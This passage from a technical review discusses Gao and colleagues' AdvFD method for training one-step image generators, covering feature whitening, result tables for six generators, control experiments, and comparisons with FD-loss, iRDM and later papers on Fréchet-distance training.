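Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening the features before computing the distance. They subtract the real features' mean and multiply by (Σr + εI)^(−½), where ε is 0.001. In the one-feature example, this amounts to dividing by the real standard deviation of 10, which brings the distance back to 2.

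Exact whitening (ε = 0) also cancels every other invertible linear change to the features, such as stretching some directions more than others. Gao and colleagues prove that such a change only rotates the whitened features, and rotating the real and generated features together doesn't change their Fréchet distance. The copy can therefore raise the distance only by responding to different properties of the images.

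Whitening also changes which errors count most, because it measures each one relative to how much photographs vary. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 among photographs, and the generated means are off by 1 and 0.1. These errors add 1 and 0.01 to the distance without whitening, and 0.01 and 0.91 with it. An artifact that almost never occurs in photographs can therefore count heavily. The constant ε limits this effect by capping the magnification of any direction at about 32 times.

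The cancellation is imperfect because the whitening uses a moving average of the real statistics, which each update treats as a constant. Larger features therefore still increase the distance until the average catches up, but a very low learning rate keeps this growth small. In training without whitening, the copy's features grew by several orders of magnitude and the generated images deteriorated badly.

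### Results for six generators

The next table compares AdvFD with the three-network FD-loss. The held-out score is the average ratio in ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP features, which neither loss uses. Real photographs score 1.

| Generator | FID, FD-loss | FID, AdvFD | FDr6, FD-loss | FDr6, AdvFD | Held-out, FD-loss | Held-out, AdvFD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JiT-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 5.53 | 3.92 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
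| JiT-L | 0.77 | 0.73 | 3.24 | 2.01 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 0.75 | 0.72 | 2.65 | 1.80 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF-B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 3.50 | 3.32 | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| pMF-L | 0.78 | 0.77 | 2.09 | 1.89 | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| pMF-H | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1.89 | 1.74 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

AdvFD lowered the held-out score by 29% to 41% for the JiT generators but by at most 7% for the pMF generators, and not at all for pMF-B. Gao and colleagues write that all three scores improved for every pMF model, but their figures for pMF-B contradict this. The pMF models already made good one-step images before this training, so they may have had fewer errors left for the copy to expose.

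All twelve FID and FDr6 values for the FD-loss baseline are identical to those Yang and colleagues published. A new training run would be very unlikely to reproduce them exactly, so they probably come from Yang and colleagues' own trained models. Some of each gap to the baseline could then come from other differences between the two teams' code. For example, guidance towards the class label may have differed. Gao and colleagues list a guidance strength of 3.0 for evaluating JiT-B, while Yang and colleagues ran their one-step JiT models without guidance. If the 3.0 setting applied to the one-step generator, it could explain part of the gain for JiT. This difference would not affect comparisons between runs that Gao and colleagues trained themselves.

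### What the controls show

Gao and colleagues ran their controls on JiT-B with the same three-network loss. PatchGAN is a discriminator that classifies small patches of an image as real or generated. DMD (distribution matching distillation) pushes generated images towards the distribution of a multi-step diffusion model, using a second diffusion model continually trained on the generator's current outputs. The column for the three training spaces is calculated from FDr6 and the held-out score.

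| Training | FID | FDr6 | Three training spaces | Three held-out spaces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FD-loss | 1.00 | 5.53 | 2.61 | 8.45 |
| FD-loss, trained for longer | 1.71 | 7.70 | 6.77 | 8.63 |
| With a frozen copy of Inception | 1.62 | 11.02 | 13.33 | 8.71 |
| With PatchGAN | 0.90 | 5.57 | 2.24 | 8.90 |
| With DMD | 1.77 | 5.90 | 5.05 | 6.75 |
| AdvFD without whitening | 10.69 | 58.50 | 76.46 | 40.54 |
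| AdvFD, whitening only the fixed networks | 13.49 | 28.32 | 34.98 | 21.66 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 1.81 | 6.03 |

Whitening the copy is clearly necessary. The most informative control is the frozen copy, which differs from AdvFD only in that its weights never change. It made all the scores worse, while the trainable copy improved them all, so the gain came from letting the network learn. But the frozen copy was a second Inception and added little new information, so the control does not show whether a different fixed network, such as DINOv2, would have helped as much.

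Longer training on the plain loss tests whether AdvFD's advantage comes from its extra computing time. FID, FDr6 and the held-out score all got worse, but the held-out score rose by only 2%, while the average in the three training spaces rose from 2.61 to 6.77. In Fréchet hacking, the training scores should improve as the others get worse, and this run shows almost the reverse. The cause may be how the researchers continued the run, for example with a learning rate too high for a nearly finished generator. They report neither the learning rate nor the number of extra steps. This result is therefore poor evidence that longer training on fixed networks is generally harmful, and the JiT-B run on Inception alone is better evidence of hacking.

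PatchGAN improved FID and the scores in the training spaces but made the held-out score 5% worse. DMD was more useful than the paper's phrase "limited gains" suggests. It lowered the held-out score by 20%, about 70% of AdvFD's improvement, but worsened FID and the other training scores.

Gao and colleagues also varied the trainable network. Starting the copy of Inception from random weights gave a held-out score of 7.63, and adapting SigLIP or MAE gave about 7.4. All three beat the 8.45 of FD-loss, but none matched the pretrained Inception's 6.03. The researchers attribute the weaker results for SigLIP and MAE to their lower sensitivity to fine textures. Because of memory limits, they trained only a small set of added weights in those two networks but all the weights in Inception, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of network type.

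They tried four weights for the copy's distance, from 0.01 to 0.20, and all improved the held-out score, to between 6.03 and 7.34. The best weight, 0.10, produced the headline result. Because they chose it using the same scores they reported, the gain for JiT-B probably looks slightly larger than it is, though the improvement at every weight suggests that the benefit is real.

### Comparison with the discriminator of 2020

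Mathiasen and Hvilshøj suggested that discriminators prevent artifacts, but they removed SNGAN's discriminator too early to settle the question. Gao and colleagues tested this better, because all their generators started from the same pretrained model and the frozen copy isolated the effect of learning.

Their result supports a narrower claim than the one from 2020. An ordinary discriminator, PatchGAN, did not improve the held-out scores. It may have removed small local flaws, which scores for whole images can miss, but the paper shows no images from that run. A discriminator gives each image one number rating how real it looks, while AdvFD's copy gives 2,048 features, and the generator has to match the mean and covariance of the photographs' features. McGan did something similar in 2017, but it trained its generator from scratch and had no fixed networks to keep training stable. R-FID's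 network, unlike the copy, stays fixed once trained.

### Using more fixed networks instead

To keep iRDM from exploiting any one feature space, Feng and colleagues kept its ten networks fixed but adjusted each one's weight in the loss during training. A network's weight is zero once the generator scores as well as real photographs in its feature space. The remaining networks share a fixed total weight, with more going to those where the generator is furthest behind. Unlike training on FID, this gives the generator no incentive to push a score below that of real photographs.

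In a test of 100 steps starting from pMF-H, the adjusted weights cut the worst of 14 ratios from 4.83 to 3.49, while equal weights cut it only to 4.06. The averages were almost the same (1.88 and 1.90). After full training, the average ratio in four held-out feature spaces fell 22%, from 1.98 to 1.54. AdvFD lowered its held-out score for the same kind of generator by 7%. These two results do not show which method is better because they use different distances and held-out networks, and nobody seems to have compared the methods directly.

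Gao and colleagues argue that more fixed networks require more memory and computing time and can still miss errors that appear as the generator changes. Their method also takes extra time, and it starts from a network that extracts much the same image features as one already in the loss. The two approaches can be combined, since a trainable copy could be added to ten fixed networks as easily as to three.

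### Missing human ratings and later papers

Nobody has published human ratings of AdvFD's images. Gao and colleagues show samples in which AdvFD gives cleaner textures and more coherent objects than FD-loss, but they picked the samples themselves. Yang and colleagues collected votes on generators trained with FD-loss, not AdvFD. All the scores in the AdvFD paper are Fréchet distances, so they can't show whether the gains would hold under a different way of comparing features. Feng and colleagues' sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares features from 14 networks, would test that without human raters.

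No later paper seems to have repeated or disputed the AdvFD experiments. *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models*, from October 2026, cites AdvFD but trains on the same three fixed networks as FD-loss. Its results are some independent evidence of the problem, after only one epoch of training. FID fell for all eight of its autoregressive generators, as did the distances in DINOv2 and CLIP features, which the loss did not use. But the distance in ConvNeXt-v2 features, which the loss also did not use, rose for five of the eight. For VAR-d24, FID improved from 2.11 to 1.24 while the ConvNeXt-v2 distance rose by 18%. Only the decoder was trained, so this is similar to the JiT-B result but does not replicate it.

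*Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, also from October 2026, addresses the problem through its choice of scores instead. It leaves the FID of 0.72 out of its comparison because Yang and colleagues optimised the Fréchet distance directly. Alongside FID, it reports the average ratio in five feature spaces that its main training does not use. When the training networks were changed to SigLIP, Inception and MAE, this average fell from 11.23 to 6.13, but the paper notes that the average was no longer an independent test because three of its five networks were now in the loss.
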